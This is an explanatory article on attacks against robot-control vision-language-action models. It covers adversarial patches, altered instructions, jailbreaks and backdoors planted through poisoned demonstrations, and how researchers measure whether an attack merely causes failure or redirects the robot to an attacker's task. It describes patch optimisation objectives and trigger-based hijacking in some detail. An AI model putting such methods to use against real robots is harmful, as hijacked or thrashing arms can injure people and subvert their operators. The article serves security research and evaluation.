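# Making Robots Fail and Making Them Obey: Targeted Attacks on Robot-Control Models and Their Real-World Validation

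## What are robot-control models, and how are they attacked?

Suppose a robot arm is told to put a blue cup on a plate, but an attacker has interfered with the AI model that controls it. The arm may drop the cup or freeze above the table. Or it may ignore the cup and do a task the attacker chose, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish bin. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) used these two tasks with a real arm, with the cup as the proper task and the chicken as the attacker's.

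An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the robot does what the attacker specified in advance. In its strongest form, task substitution, the robot completes a different task of several steps. Li and colleagues reviewed existing attacks and found that most kept the robot from finishing its task or left it motionless, and that most had not been tested on a physical robot. Much of the reason is how these models turn images into movements.

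### From camera image to movement

For decades, robots ran mostly on hand-written rules, which worked in controlled settings but needed extensive reprogramming for each new task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces these rules with a single trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The trained model is called a policy when it acts as the controller, choosing the robot's next action from what the robot senses.

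Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to answer questions about images, and train it further on recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks. This training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated action, given the accompanying image and instruction. It doesn't measure whether the robot completed the task, so the model learns to imitate whatever movement the data pair with a scene.

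Attack research most often targets OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations and takes one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Two vision encoders divide the image into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector then converts these lists into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the instruction. The language model outputs an action instead of text.

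That action consists of seven numbers, which Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write as

[ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

The three P terms shift the robot's hand along the three axes of space, the three R terms rotate it about those axes, and the last number opens or closes the gripper. The movements are small and relative to where the hand already is, so reaching for a cup takes a long sequence of actions. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a good consumer graphics card.

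After each action, the camera takes a new picture showing the result, and the model computes the next action from it. This is called closed-loop control, and it lets the model recover from mistakes. In tests by Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), reported in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, one model missed a green pepper and reached for it again. Another missed a bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space, apparently because it relied too much on its joint positions and too little on the camera.

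Because the model works in a loop, small errors can grow over a run, as Wang and colleagues point out. This helps an attacker who only wants the task to fail. Making the robot put the chicken in the bin is harder, because the arm has to approach, grasp, carry and release in the right order while the model keeps receiving new images.

### How a model represents an action

VLAs differ in how they produce the seven numbers, and an attack designed for one representation may have no equivalent in another.

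OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and picks one bin per number, much as a language model picks the next word. The range covers the middle 98% of the values in the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen the bins. Neighbouring bins are about 0.007 apart by Wang and colleagues' figures, so an attack that shifts the model's choice by one bin hardly changes the robot's movement.

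Binning works poorly for fast robots. A robot that needs dozens of commands a second cannot wait for a large model to run before each one, so many newer models predict an action chunk, a short run of actions that the robot carries out before the model takes in a new image. Writing out a chunk in bins can take hundreds of tokens (the discrete symbols a language model reads and writes), most of them nearly the same as those before them. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed the problem with a small model that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the number of steps along the curve rose from 25 to 800, the binned model got steadily worse, until it only repeated its first value.

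Their remedy first compresses the chunk, using the same mathematics as JPEG image compression. A cosine transform rewrites each movement signal as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding removes the waves that contribute little, and a further step merges common combinations into single tokens. π0-FAST, the model that uses this scheme, still picks tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but each token describes part of the shape of a whole movement rather than one number at one instant, as in OpenVLA.

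The original π0 has no vocabulary of actions at all. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, generate a chunk of 50 actions by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. The model starts with a chunk A of pure random noise and improves it in ten small steps of size δ = 0.1:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

Here τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished chunk), and o stands for everything the robot observes: two or three camera images, the instruction and its joint angles. The function v, learned in training, gives the direction in which to move the numbers to make them resemble demonstrated movements. The resulting values are continuous rather than restricted to bins. Black and colleagues carried out 16 actions over 0.8 seconds on their slower arms, and 25 actions over half a second on the faster robots, before running the model again. During those intervals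 the arm moves without using new camera images.

The successor model, π0.5, adds a stage that turns a broad request, such as "put away the dishes", into a written subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then generates a continuous chunk of movements for that subtask. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the movements depend on the subtask and the current observation, and the original request affects them only through the subtask. A wrong subtask would therefore carry through into the movements.

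Chunk lengths vary with the set-up, even for one model. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has π0.5 predict ten actions on a standard benchmark and replan after five. Such details limit how widely a result applies. Li and colleagues wanted to run every known attack on three models, but had to leave π0-FAST out of two because those attacks only work when actions are divided into bins.

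### Routes of attack

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on VLAs into those made while the robot is running and those made earlier, while the model is being trained.

Attacks on a running robot change the model's inputs and leave its weights alone. Many alter the camera image. The best-known tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or pasted image that the attacker has optimised to change the model's output when it comes into view. Other attacks alter the surface texture of an object in the scene. The attacker needs a way to get the patch or object in front of the camera, or to tamper with the image before it reaches the model.

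An attacker who can change the instruction, the model's other input, may add words or characters that look meaningless to a person but shift the predicted action. Jailbreaks also work through language, but they disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, which the robot understands and carries out. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test with hundreds of these disguised requests. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. These scores measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it can withstand a patch on the table that changes the image while the request stays harmless.

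Data poisoning changes the model itself during training. The attacker adds altered demonstrations to the training data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a word or a particular state of the robot. Without it, the model performs its task about as well as an unpoisoned one, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs a way into the training process, for instance through a shared dataset or by publishing a doctored copy of a model, and must later get the trigger into the scene.

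The attacker's knowledge of the victim model matters as much as the route of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. For a patch, the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would shift the predicted action, and the attacker uses it to adjust the patch over many rounds. Wang and colleagues made their patches this way. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and must either learn from the model's responses or prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they can access, hoping it also works on the target. Access to the model is separate from access to the robot, since someone can have a full copy of a public model without ever going near a machine that runs it.

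### LIBERO and the three kinds of test

Most of the numbers in this field come from a simulated tabletop called LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks without losing old ones, a question with no connection to security. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that human operators recorded by steering the simulated arm. Attack papers normally use four suites of ten tasks:

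- **LIBERO-Spatial** asks for a bowl on a plate every time, but there are two identical bowls and only their positions tell them apart.
- **LIBERO-Object** changes the object that the robot must pick up and place.
- **LIBERO-Goal** keeps the same objects in the same layout and changes only the goal. The instructions, which *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists, include "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate".
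- **LIBERO-Long**, also known as LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, e.g. putting two different mugs on two different plates.

A trial is one attempt at one task, from a starting arrangement of objects until the robot succeeds or runs out of time. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object and determines success by checking conditions such as On(bowl, plate), so nobody has to judge by eye. But the check covers only the instructed task, so it doesn't distinguish a dropped bowl from one put in the wrong place unless the researcher writes a separate condition for the attacker's goal.

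The clean success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its proper task with no attack present. Kim and colleagues ran 500 trials per LIBERO suite, 50 for each task, and raised OpenVLA's average from 76.5% to 97.1% with a version called OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions in chunks of eight. Plain OpenVLA succeeded in only 53.7% of trials on LIBERO-Long. Because it fails almost half of those trials without an attack, a count of its failures under attack means little without the clean success rate.

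A run in LIBERO is a closed-loop test because the simulated arm moves and the next image shows the result. But the images are computer graphics, and the physics is simulated.

Attacks can also be tested on recorded real images. Researchers add the attack to photographs from past robot sessions and measure how far the model's predicted action moves from the recorded one. A common source is BridgeData V2, which has 60,096 recorded runs in 24 environments. The images are real, but no arm moves, and the next frame in the recording stays the same whatever the model outputs. Such a test can therefore show that an attack changes individual predictions, but not that the changes would add up to a completed task.

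Only physical trials combine a real robot, a real camera and a closed loop. They are slow because a person has to set up the objects, watch the arm and reset the scene, so researchers run fewer of them. Even without attacks to test, Kim and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite in LIBERO but only 10 to 24 per task on a real two-armed robot. Wang and colleagues used all three settings in one paper, with BridgeData V2, LIBERO and a physical arm, so their headline results need to be read separately for each setting.

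### The models in use at the end of 2026

The robot models that companies now offer are newer than the ones in the attack literature. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Only DeepMind's robotics partners can use it. 凤凰网 reports an evaluation on more than 200 real tasks and a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot sorted car parts with 96% success, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. In October, Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, opened a test version of a paid service. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload their own robot data, the company trains its latest model on them, and the customers' robots then query the trained model over the internet. Research models have also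 grown, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion parameters, nearly eighty times the size of OpenVLA.

Attack research has stayed with models whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues were still testing on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, all from 2024 or 2025. These models are capable and laboratories still build on them, but white-box results on them do not necessarily carry over to a hosted model whose weights outsiders cannot see. Hosting offers less protection against data poisoning. A customer who uploads demonstrations from a contaminated source could, in principle, introduce the contamination into training without anyone outside the company having access to the weights.

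## How can one tell control of a robot from mere failure?

If we only count failed tasks, a robot that drops the blue cup scores the same as one that puts the chicken in the bin, though only the second did what the attacker wanted. Other outcomes fall between these two, with the attacker in partial control.

### From failure to a substitute task

One can rank outcomes by how much of the robot's behaviour the attacker determines. From least to most control, they are unspecified failure, a stopped arm, one chosen movement or direction, a chosen object, and a complete substitute task.

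An observer can record unspecified failure without knowing anything about the attacker, by checking whether time ran out before the robot finished its proper task. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives a simulated example in which a robot told to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket moves away from both. Slowness can also count as failure. Wang and colleagues stopped each run at the maximum length found in the training demonstrations for its task suite, so they counted a robot that needed slightly longer as having failed.

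To show that an attack stopped a robot arm, an observer has to see the arm stay still and know that it would have moved without the attack. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, checked both on a real arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when a printed patch came into view, resumed when the patch was gone and stopped again when it returned.

The observer needs to see the chosen movement, such as "go left" or "open the gripper", when the attack is present and not otherwise. In another simulated run in *TMT*, the arm approaches the right object and the gripper then opens at the wrong moment, which ruins the task but achieves nothing else. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task needs several different movements in order, so keeping up one movement for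 longer doesn't turn it into a task.

To show that an attacker controlled which object a robot picked up, an observer must see the gripper take the item the attacker named while the instructed item is also within reach. For example, in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a real robot arm to pick up a toy bee, and the attack aimed to make it pick up a watch instead.

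A substitute task is complete only if the scene ends in the state the attacker specified, such as the chicken in the bin, and not merely if the robot handles the right object. The robot must still be under its original instruction when this happens. The attacker must also specify the end state before the run, because otherwise almost any odd result could pass for the intended one.

### Measures of whole trials

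Three measures give each trial a yes or a no. The commonest is the failure rate under attack:

failure rate = 1 − (trials that complete the proper task ÷ all attacked trials)

A failure rate can establish only unspecified failure, because robots fail for many reasons that don't involve control. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) added ordinary visual noise to a VLA's camera images, without aiming to make the robot do anything in particular, and measured average failure rates from 48% for one common type of noise to 85% for another.

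The share of static trials can establish a stopped arm:

static share = trials in which the arm stays still throughout ÷ all attacked trials

Li and colleagues use this measure both for attacks that freeze the robot and for an attack that forces the gripper open, so a high figure does not always mean the arm was motionless.

Only the target completion rate can establish a substitute task:

target completion rate = trials that complete the attacker's task ÷ all attacked trials

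If the attacker's task is to pick up a particular object, completing that task can show that the attacker chose the object. A robot rarely completes an attacker's task by accident. When Ye and colleagues replaced their optimised images with random noise, the target completion rate was between 0% and 1.6% in every setting they tried.

Researchers differ over what counts as completing the attacker's task. Ye and colleagues accept any run in which the robot finishes it. Li and colleagues say the robot must exactly reproduce a predefined sequence of actions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues require the robot to reach the attacker's final state and leave the proper task undone, and they count only episodes in which the unattacked robot can do both tasks when asked plainly.

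Counting only episodes in which the model can do the attacker's task on a plain request is fair, since nobody can redirect a robot to a task it can't do, but it shrinks the denominator. The reported success rate for OpenVLA is 91.8%. The model did the attacker's task on a plain request in only 69.4% of episodes, so if the excluded episodes counted as misses, the rate would be at most about 64%.

The two attack success rates also measure different things. Puthumanaillam and colleagues search for a new altered instruction in each episode and try candidates in that same episode, so their rate is the share of episodes for which they found a working attack. Ye and colleagues prepare one image change per pair of tasks, then test it on object layouts they had not used in preparing it, so their rate is how often a finished attack works in a new scene.

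### Measures of single actions

Other measures look at the numbers the model outputs at each step. Normalised action discrepancy, which Wang and colleagues introduced, compares the size of an error with the largest error possible:

discrepancy = average over the chosen action numbers of (|attacked value − correct value| ÷ largest possible deviation from the correct value)

Suppose a sideways command can run from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The largest possible deviation is then 1.2, at the −1 end. Attacked values of 0.8 and −0.4 are both off by 0.6, so both score 50%, even though they are off in opposite directions. The measure can therefore show that an attack strongly disturbs the robot, but not that it steers the robot in a chosen direction. It is useful when failure rates are too close to 100% to distinguish attacks. Two of Wang and colleagues' attacks each caused failure in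 99.8% of simulated trials, but their discrepancies were 14.1% and 21.0%.

Target direction shift keeps the sign. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerTrace*, use it for world action models, which predict a short video of the future along with the robot's actions. At each step they run the model on the same scene with and without the attack:

target direction shift = average of (attacked value − unattacked value) ÷ half the value's range × 100%

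The formula assumes that the attacker wants the value to rise. In the example above, if the unattacked model outputs the correct 0.2, an attacked value of 0.8 gives +60% and −0.4 gives −60%. Dai and colleagues found that plain image noise cut one model's success on LIBERO-Long from 94% to 52%, with a shift of only −0.7%. The noise made the robot fail without pushing it in the attacker's direction. A large positive shift can show that an attack pushed the robot in the direction the attacker chose.

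Attack precision, from Han and colleagues, counts how often the robot takes the action the attacker specified:

attack precision = average over trials of (steps matching the target action ÷ all steps in the trial)

The share of steps in which the model's action matches the target action can show that an attack produced one chosen movement, or a stopped arm if the target action is to stay still. This measure needs a baseline, because OpenVLA matched the target action in 25% of its steps with no patch in view.

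None of these measures can show that the robot carried out a substitute task, even if the attacker supplies a different target action for every step. A correct grasping movement is useless if the hand is three centimetres from the object. Ye and colleagues compared their own attack with three others that matched the target actions more closely on recorded images. When the robot moved, all three failed and their own attack succeeded.

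Comparing whole paths only partly helps to distinguish control from failure. Ye and colleagues also report a Hijack Score, which is higher when the robot's hand follows a path closer to the one for the attacker's task than to the one for the proper task. On one model, their patch scored slightly higher than an older method (0.125 versus 0.110), but its target completion rate was lower (19.2% versus 23.6%).

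### What "attack success rate" can mean

Papers may report any of these quantities as "attack success rate", or ASR. Li and colleagues use subscripts to distinguish three versions, for failed, static and attacker-chosen outcomes, but print them side by side in one table. An attack listed at 100% in that table may only have made the robot fail, while one listed at 75% made it carry out a sequence the attacker chose.

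Calling an attack "targeted" doesn't show that it controls the robot. Wang and colleagues optimise one attack toward chosen action values but score its success by task failure. Han and colleagues also steer toward a chosen action and define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of failed runs, though they report attack precision separately. Under that definition, OpenVLA has an ASR of 23.5% even with no patch, and 39.5% with a harmless one.

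*BadVLA* (2025) describes its backdoor as a targeted design, but its success formula contains no term for a behaviour the attacker chose:

ASR = (1 − S₁ ÷ B₁) × (S₀ ÷ B₀), capped at 100%

S is the success rate of the backdoored model and B is that of an ordinary model, with the trigger present (1) or absent (0). The first factor rises as the backdoored model fails more often with the trigger present, and the second falls if the backdoor damages normal performance. In a can-grasping test, the ordinary model succeeded in 80% of trials without the trigger and 70% with it, while the backdoored model succeeded in 70% without it and 0% with it. The formula gives (1 − 0) × (70 ÷ 80) = 87.5%, although the robot failed every trial with the trigger present.

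The difference can be much larger. Two simpler poisoning methods in the same paper left the robot unable to do anything, with or without the trigger. They score 0% by this formula but would score 100% by failure rate.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by reporting both the drop in success, on average 31% to 40%, and how far the arm strayed from its path. Neither measure shows whether the robot performed a task the attacker chose.

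Attacks on vision-language models, which output text instead of movements, can disrupt a model far more often than they control it. In *VisInject* (2026), altered images disrupted the answer in 66.4% of 6,615 test pairs but inserted the attacker's content in only 0.756%. Huang and colleagues argue that backdoors aimed at a whole task should be judged by target completion.

### An invented example

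Suppose researchers run 100 attacked trials with the cup and the chicken. In 90 of them the robot fails to put the cup on the plate, and in 35 it puts the chicken in the bin. Without an attack, it fails 25 trials in 100.

The two attacked counts add up to 125 because a robot that bins the chicken and ignores the cup is counted in both. Such counts could also add up to less than 100 if few robots failed and even fewer did the attacker's task. The totals don't determine the exact size of the overlap. At least 25 trials must be in both groups, but up to 10 robots might have done both tasks, since a robot can put the cup on the plate and also bin the chicken. Real results overlap heavily too. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed the proper task in 94.6% of eligible episodes and reached the attacker's final state in 93.2%.

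If no robot did both jobs, the 90 failures consist of 35 robots that put the chicken in the bin, 20 that never moved and 35 that thrashed about. The other 10 put the cup on the plate as told.

The measures of single actions require a record of every step. Suppose the plate is straight ahead and the bin is to the left. Sideways commands range from −1 to 1, where positive values mean left, and the unattacked model would always have output the correct value, 0. The attacker's target action is a leftward command of 0.5. Robots that reach the bin output 0.5 in 40% of their steps and 0 in the rest. Thrashing robots output 0.5 in 40% of their steps, −0.5 in another 40% and 0 in the rest. All other robots output 0 at every step.

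| Measure | Calculation | Result | Most it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under attack | 1 − 10/100 | 90% | Unspecified failure |
| Static share | 20/100 | 20% | A stopped arm |
| Target completion rate | 35/100 | 35% | A complete substitute task |
| Normalised action discrepancy | 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 21% | Disturbance in no particular direction |
| Attack precision | 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.4 | 28% | One chosen movement |
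| Target direction shift | 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 7% | One chosen direction |

The thrashing robots account for two-thirds of the action discrepancy. They count exactly as much toward attack precision as the robots that reached the bin. Their leftward and rightward commands cancel out in the direction shift, but the remaining 7% looks negligible even though the attack completed its task 35 times.

The failure rate was already 25% without the attack, so the attack added 65 percentage points to reach 90%. Physical robots often fail even when no one is attacking them. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot succeeded in only 72% of unattacked trials on one task and 58% on another. Under attack, its success rates fell to 12% and 8%, so the attack's effect is still clear.

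Comparing an attack patch with no patch may overstate the attack's effect, however, because any unfamiliar object can confuse a model. On LIBERO-Object, Han and colleagues measured a failure rate of 11.6% with no patch and 38.0% with a harmless one. A fair test therefore needs to compare the attack patch with a harmless patch.

A paper could report the invented attack's success rate as 90% if it counted failures, or 65% if it measured the drop in the robot's success rate. The formula in *BadVLA* gives 87%, assuming that the trigger does not affect an ordinary model and the backdoor does not affect normal performance. Suppose the robot could do both tasks on request in only 70 of the starting arrangements, and all 35 target completions were among those. The rule of Puthumanaillam and colleagues would then give 35 of 70, or 50%. The plain target completion rate is 35%.

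### Is control worse than failure?

The scale ranks outcomes by how much the attacker determines, which is not the same as how much harm they do.

Control is worse than mere failure partly because the attacker can choose the consequence. In simulation, Ye and colleagues tested substitute tasks that included turning on a stove when the user had asked for an object to be moved. Control is also harder to notice, since an arm that thrashes or drops things at least gives a warning. In the simulated runs in *TMT*, one backdoored robot grasps and carries a "toxic box" instead of the groceries, and its movements remain "locally coherent". A bystander who had not heard the instruction would see a robot working normally and have no reason to press the emergency stop.

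An arm that thrashes can injure someone before anybody reacts. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements during their successful physical attacks and considered these movements a significant risk to people nearby. During one attack by Li and colleagues, a real arm lost control and crashed into a rubbish bin. The attackers didn't need to plan a task to cause either outcome. By contrast, many substitute tasks in the literature are harmless in themselves, such as picking up an orange instead of an apple.

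Whether a stopped robot arm is safe depends on what it was doing. On a packing line, a stop mostly causes delay, and emergency buttons are designed to stop the arm. But a robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame, or while supporting someone getting out of bed, creates a danger.

So harm needs to be measured separately. *SABER* (2026), which attacks VLAs by altering their instructions, has separate scores for task failure, longer action sequences and violations of physical constraints. On average, its attacks cut task success by 20.6%, lengthened action sequences by 55% and raised constraint violations by 33%. Some altered instructions led the robot to act more safely or efficiently than the original instructions did.

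Control is probably most dangerous, compared with mere failure, when an attacker needs one particular result or when people rely on noticing a malfunction. Close to people, a violent failure can be worse than most of the substitute tasks that researchers have tested. None of the measures in the table would capture this, because none includes force or the distance to a person. Action discrepancy rises with the size of a wrong movement, but the score is the same whether the robot swings through empty air or at someone's head.

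## Why do most attacks end in failure or a stopped arm?

An attacker makes a patch by choosing a score and changing the pixels over many rounds to improve it. If the score rewards wrong movements, the patch will cause them, but there is no reason to expect it to make the robot do a specific task, such as putting chicken in a bin. Most published attacks on VLAs have used scores of this kind, or scores that reward the robot for staying still. This is partly by choice, since failure is easy to produce and count, but a score for a whole task is also much harder to write and satisfy.

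### Three ways to spoil a movement

Wang and colleagues posted their paper in 2024 and published it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025. Later papers use its three attack objectives as baselines.

A shift of one bin hardly changes the robot's movement, so the researchers wrote objectives that depend on how far and in which direction the hand moves.

One objective pushes actions to their extremes. For each action number, the attacker finds the end of the range that lies farther from the correct value, and changes the patch to minimise

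(expected value − farther extreme)²

The expected value is the average of all 256 bins, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It shifts a little with every change to the patch, even when the most probable bin stays the same, so the attacker can tell whether the patch is improving. Suppose a sideways command can run from −1 to 1. The attack pushes it toward −1 if the correct value is 0.2, and toward 1 if the correct value is −0.2. The hand's path therefore depends on the correct action, and the attacker doesn't choose where the hand goes.

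Another objective is to move the robot in any wrong direction. The attack treats the three position numbers as an arrow in space and lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked arrow and the correct one. Cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An extra term rewards a larger distance between the arrows' tips.

Only the Targeted Manipulation Attack lets the attacker choose a value for one or more of the seven action numbers. The attacker then optimises the patch to raise the probability of each chosen value at every step, whatever else is in the camera image.

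In the main experiments, the chosen value was always zero. Each position number gives relative movement along one axis, so zero means no movement along that axis, and forcing all three to zero would hold the hand in place. Wang and colleagues saw the arm's range of motion shrink along the axis they attacked. They scored the attack by how often the robot failed its task.

By that score, nearly every attack on OpenVLA worked. The researchers prepared each patch on the version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO-Long and tried it on the versions for all four suites. Pushing the position numbers to their extremes caused failure in 100% of runs, bending the direction in 89.7%, and forcing all three numbers to zero in 100%. The robot failed 23.5% of runs with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. A cruder attack, which only lowered the probability of the correct bin, caused failure in 99.5%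 of runs, so the specialised objectives had almost no room to do better.

In a harder test, the researchers prepared the patches on real photographs from BridgeData V2 and then tried them in the simulator. Pushing to extremes still caused failure in every run and forcing zeros in 86.6%, compared with about 79% for the cruder attack and 70.7% for bending the direction.

The failure rate is a poor measure of whether a targeted attack achieved its objective. In one run, the patch held one of the hand's rotations at zero, as intended, but the robot still picked up the bowl because the grasp did not need that rotation, so the run counted as an unsuccessful attack. On average, forcing this rotation to zero caused failure in 67.6% of runs, well below the figures for the other six numbers.

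In their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues also tried to force one position number to 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1. With the patches prepared in simulation, the model's output missed the chosen value by 0.05 to 0.13 on average, or roughly 7 to 19 bins. This small error is better evidence of steering than any failure rate. The robot failed 74% to 88% of these runs, but a hand that keeps moving at −0.5 along one axis only drifts to one side until time runs out.

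Some of the finished patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too few robots and camera angles, and so rely on what the training robot looked like. If they are right, the patches may work by interfering with the model's ability to locate the robot's arm. That would make the robot fail at almost any task, but it wouldn't direct the robot to do a different one.

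### An attack aimed at stillness

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the arm. Some models have an output that means "do nothing", and others have one that marks the end of a sequence of actions. The attack changes the camera image so that the model produces one of these outputs at once, whatever the user has asked for. To make the image work across requests, the researchers optimised it against many instructions together and searched for rewordings that made the model especially hard to freeze.

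On average, 95.4% of the altered images froze OpenVLA, 73.3% froze SpatialVLA (another open VLA) and 59.8% froze π0. For images optimised against a single instruction, the rates were 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5%. Most of the gain on OpenVLA came from using more instructions, which raised the rate to 92.0% without the search for difficult wordings.

Stopping an arm is an easy goal for an attacker because of the closed loop between the arm's movements and what its camera sees. When an attack makes the arm move, the view changes and the altered image may no longer suit it, so an attacker who wants the robot to complete a task has to succeed again in every new view. When an attack makes the arm stop, the next picture is nearly the same as the last one, so whatever froze the robot once will probably freeze it again. Wang, Li and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring inaction to wrong actions.

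The argument also affects how to interpret their results, because they counted images that froze the model rather than whole robot runs, and tested only with simulated data. If nothing in the scene moves, one image can reasonably represent a run. A person reaching across the table would change the image, and the experiments don't show whether the arm would then stay frozen.

### The same attacks on three models

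In November 2025, Li and colleagues published AttackVLA, a benchmark that compares earlier attacks by running them on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, rounded to whole numbers. BadVLA and TabVLA are backdoors, and RoboGCG adds optimised text to the instruction.

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
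| Push to extremes | Failed task | 100% | 39% | – |
| Bend the direction | Failed task | 94% | 44% | – |
| Force chosen values | Failed task | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| RoboGCG | Static arm | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| FreezeVLA | Static arm | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| BadVLA, physical trigger | Failed task | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| TabVLA, visual trigger | Static arm | 97% | 74% | 94% |
| No attack | Failed task | 8–12% | 39–43% | 22–25% |

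The last row comes from a separate part of the paper, where Li and colleagues ran their own backdoored models without the trigger. These models may be somewhat worse than ordinary ones, so the row is only a rough baseline. SpatialVLA failed about as often under two of the attacks, pushing actions to extremes and bending the direction, as the backdoored models did with no attack. On π0-FAST, the same is true of forcing chosen values. Puthumanaillam and colleagues measured a 14.5% failure rate for an unattacked π0-FAST. Against that baseline, forcing chosen values added about ten percentage points.

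The LIBERO-Long suite inflates SpatialVLA's average failure rates. The three objectives gave failure rates of 83% to 99% on that suite, but the backdoored versions of SpatialVLA also failed 77% to 86% of runs there with no trigger in view. Without LIBERO-Long, the averages fall to 25%, 28% and 40%. The clearest real effect is on LIBERO-Spatial, where forcing chosen values gave a 60% failure rate against a baseline of 22% to 27%. Li and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing backdoors, that a failed run may be due to the attack or to the model's own limits.

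The FreezeVLA row repeats the original paper's figures to the decimal in every suite, so it is not a second measurement. The only difference is that the original calls the third model π0. The newer label, π0-FAST, is probably right, because the attack's stop signal is a token, which π0-FAST has and the flow-matching π0 lacks. Han and colleagues print the same OpenVLA figures in a table of failure rates. These figures therefore come from one experiment, but the three papers differ on whether it counted frozen arms or failed tasks.

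Li and colleagues concluded from this collection that existing attacks made robots fail or stop. They add that researchers had barely explored attacks that make a robot carry out a long sequence of the attacker's choosing, which are harder because they need "precise, sustained control over a sequence of actions". Their classification is strict, because RoboGCG and the forced-value attack are targeted in the ordinary sense that they name an action in advance, even though that action is only a single movement or a static arm. Their conclusion was fair for the attacks in the table. Newer attacks, including BackdoorVLA from the same paper, have begun to aim at whole tasks, but disruption remains a common goal, as in *SABER*, from March 2026.

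### Do action tokenizers explain the difference?

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their action tokenizers, the schemes that turn movements into tokens. They suggest that models with simple bins are easier to attack. In the table, OpenVLA, which bins each number separately, was the most vulnerable to all five attacks that change a running model's inputs.

SpatialVLA also bins its actions, though on a grid adapted to the data. The three objectives affected it far less, so binning alone can't explain the difference. The models also differ in their language models, training data and representations of space, and researchers had used OpenVLA to design and tune most of the attacks. When Wang and colleagues tried their OpenVLA patches on LLaRA, a model with a different design, the strongest patches raised the failure rate by only 6 to 15 percentage points, depending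 on the difficulty of the task. A comparison of three models can't separate all these causes.

Stronger attacks have also caused failures in models that don't use simple bins. Han and colleagues tested patches that look like ordinary pictures on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and report failure rates of 79.3% to 100% across their settings.

In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked π0.5, whose flow-matching stage produces movements without action tokens. They recomputed a faint change to the camera image each time the model planned its next movements. On one LIBERO-Spatial task, the success rate fell by 98 percentage points. With a weaker change, it fell by 91 points on that task but by only 35 and 47 points on two others.

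Flow matching even gave these attackers more to target, because the model turns noise into a movement through several small steps. Pan and colleagues rewarded disturbance at each step as well as in the final movement. With the faintest image change they tried, this cut success on the main task by 38 points, compared with 17 when they rewarded disturbance in the final movement alone.

Ye and colleagues, who count completed substitute tasks, come closer to a controlled comparison. Three of their models share one vision-language model and differ in how they generate actions. Which model was hardest to redirect depended on the type of attack. With a patch in view, their method redirected the robot in 67% and 48% of trials on two flow-matching models, but in only 18% on a model that outputs continuous numbers directly. With slight changes to the whole image instead, the figures were 80%, 94% and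 80%, in the same order. A fourth model, which uses π0-FAST's tokenizer with a smaller language model, was redirected in 52% of trials with patches and 45% with whole-image changes.

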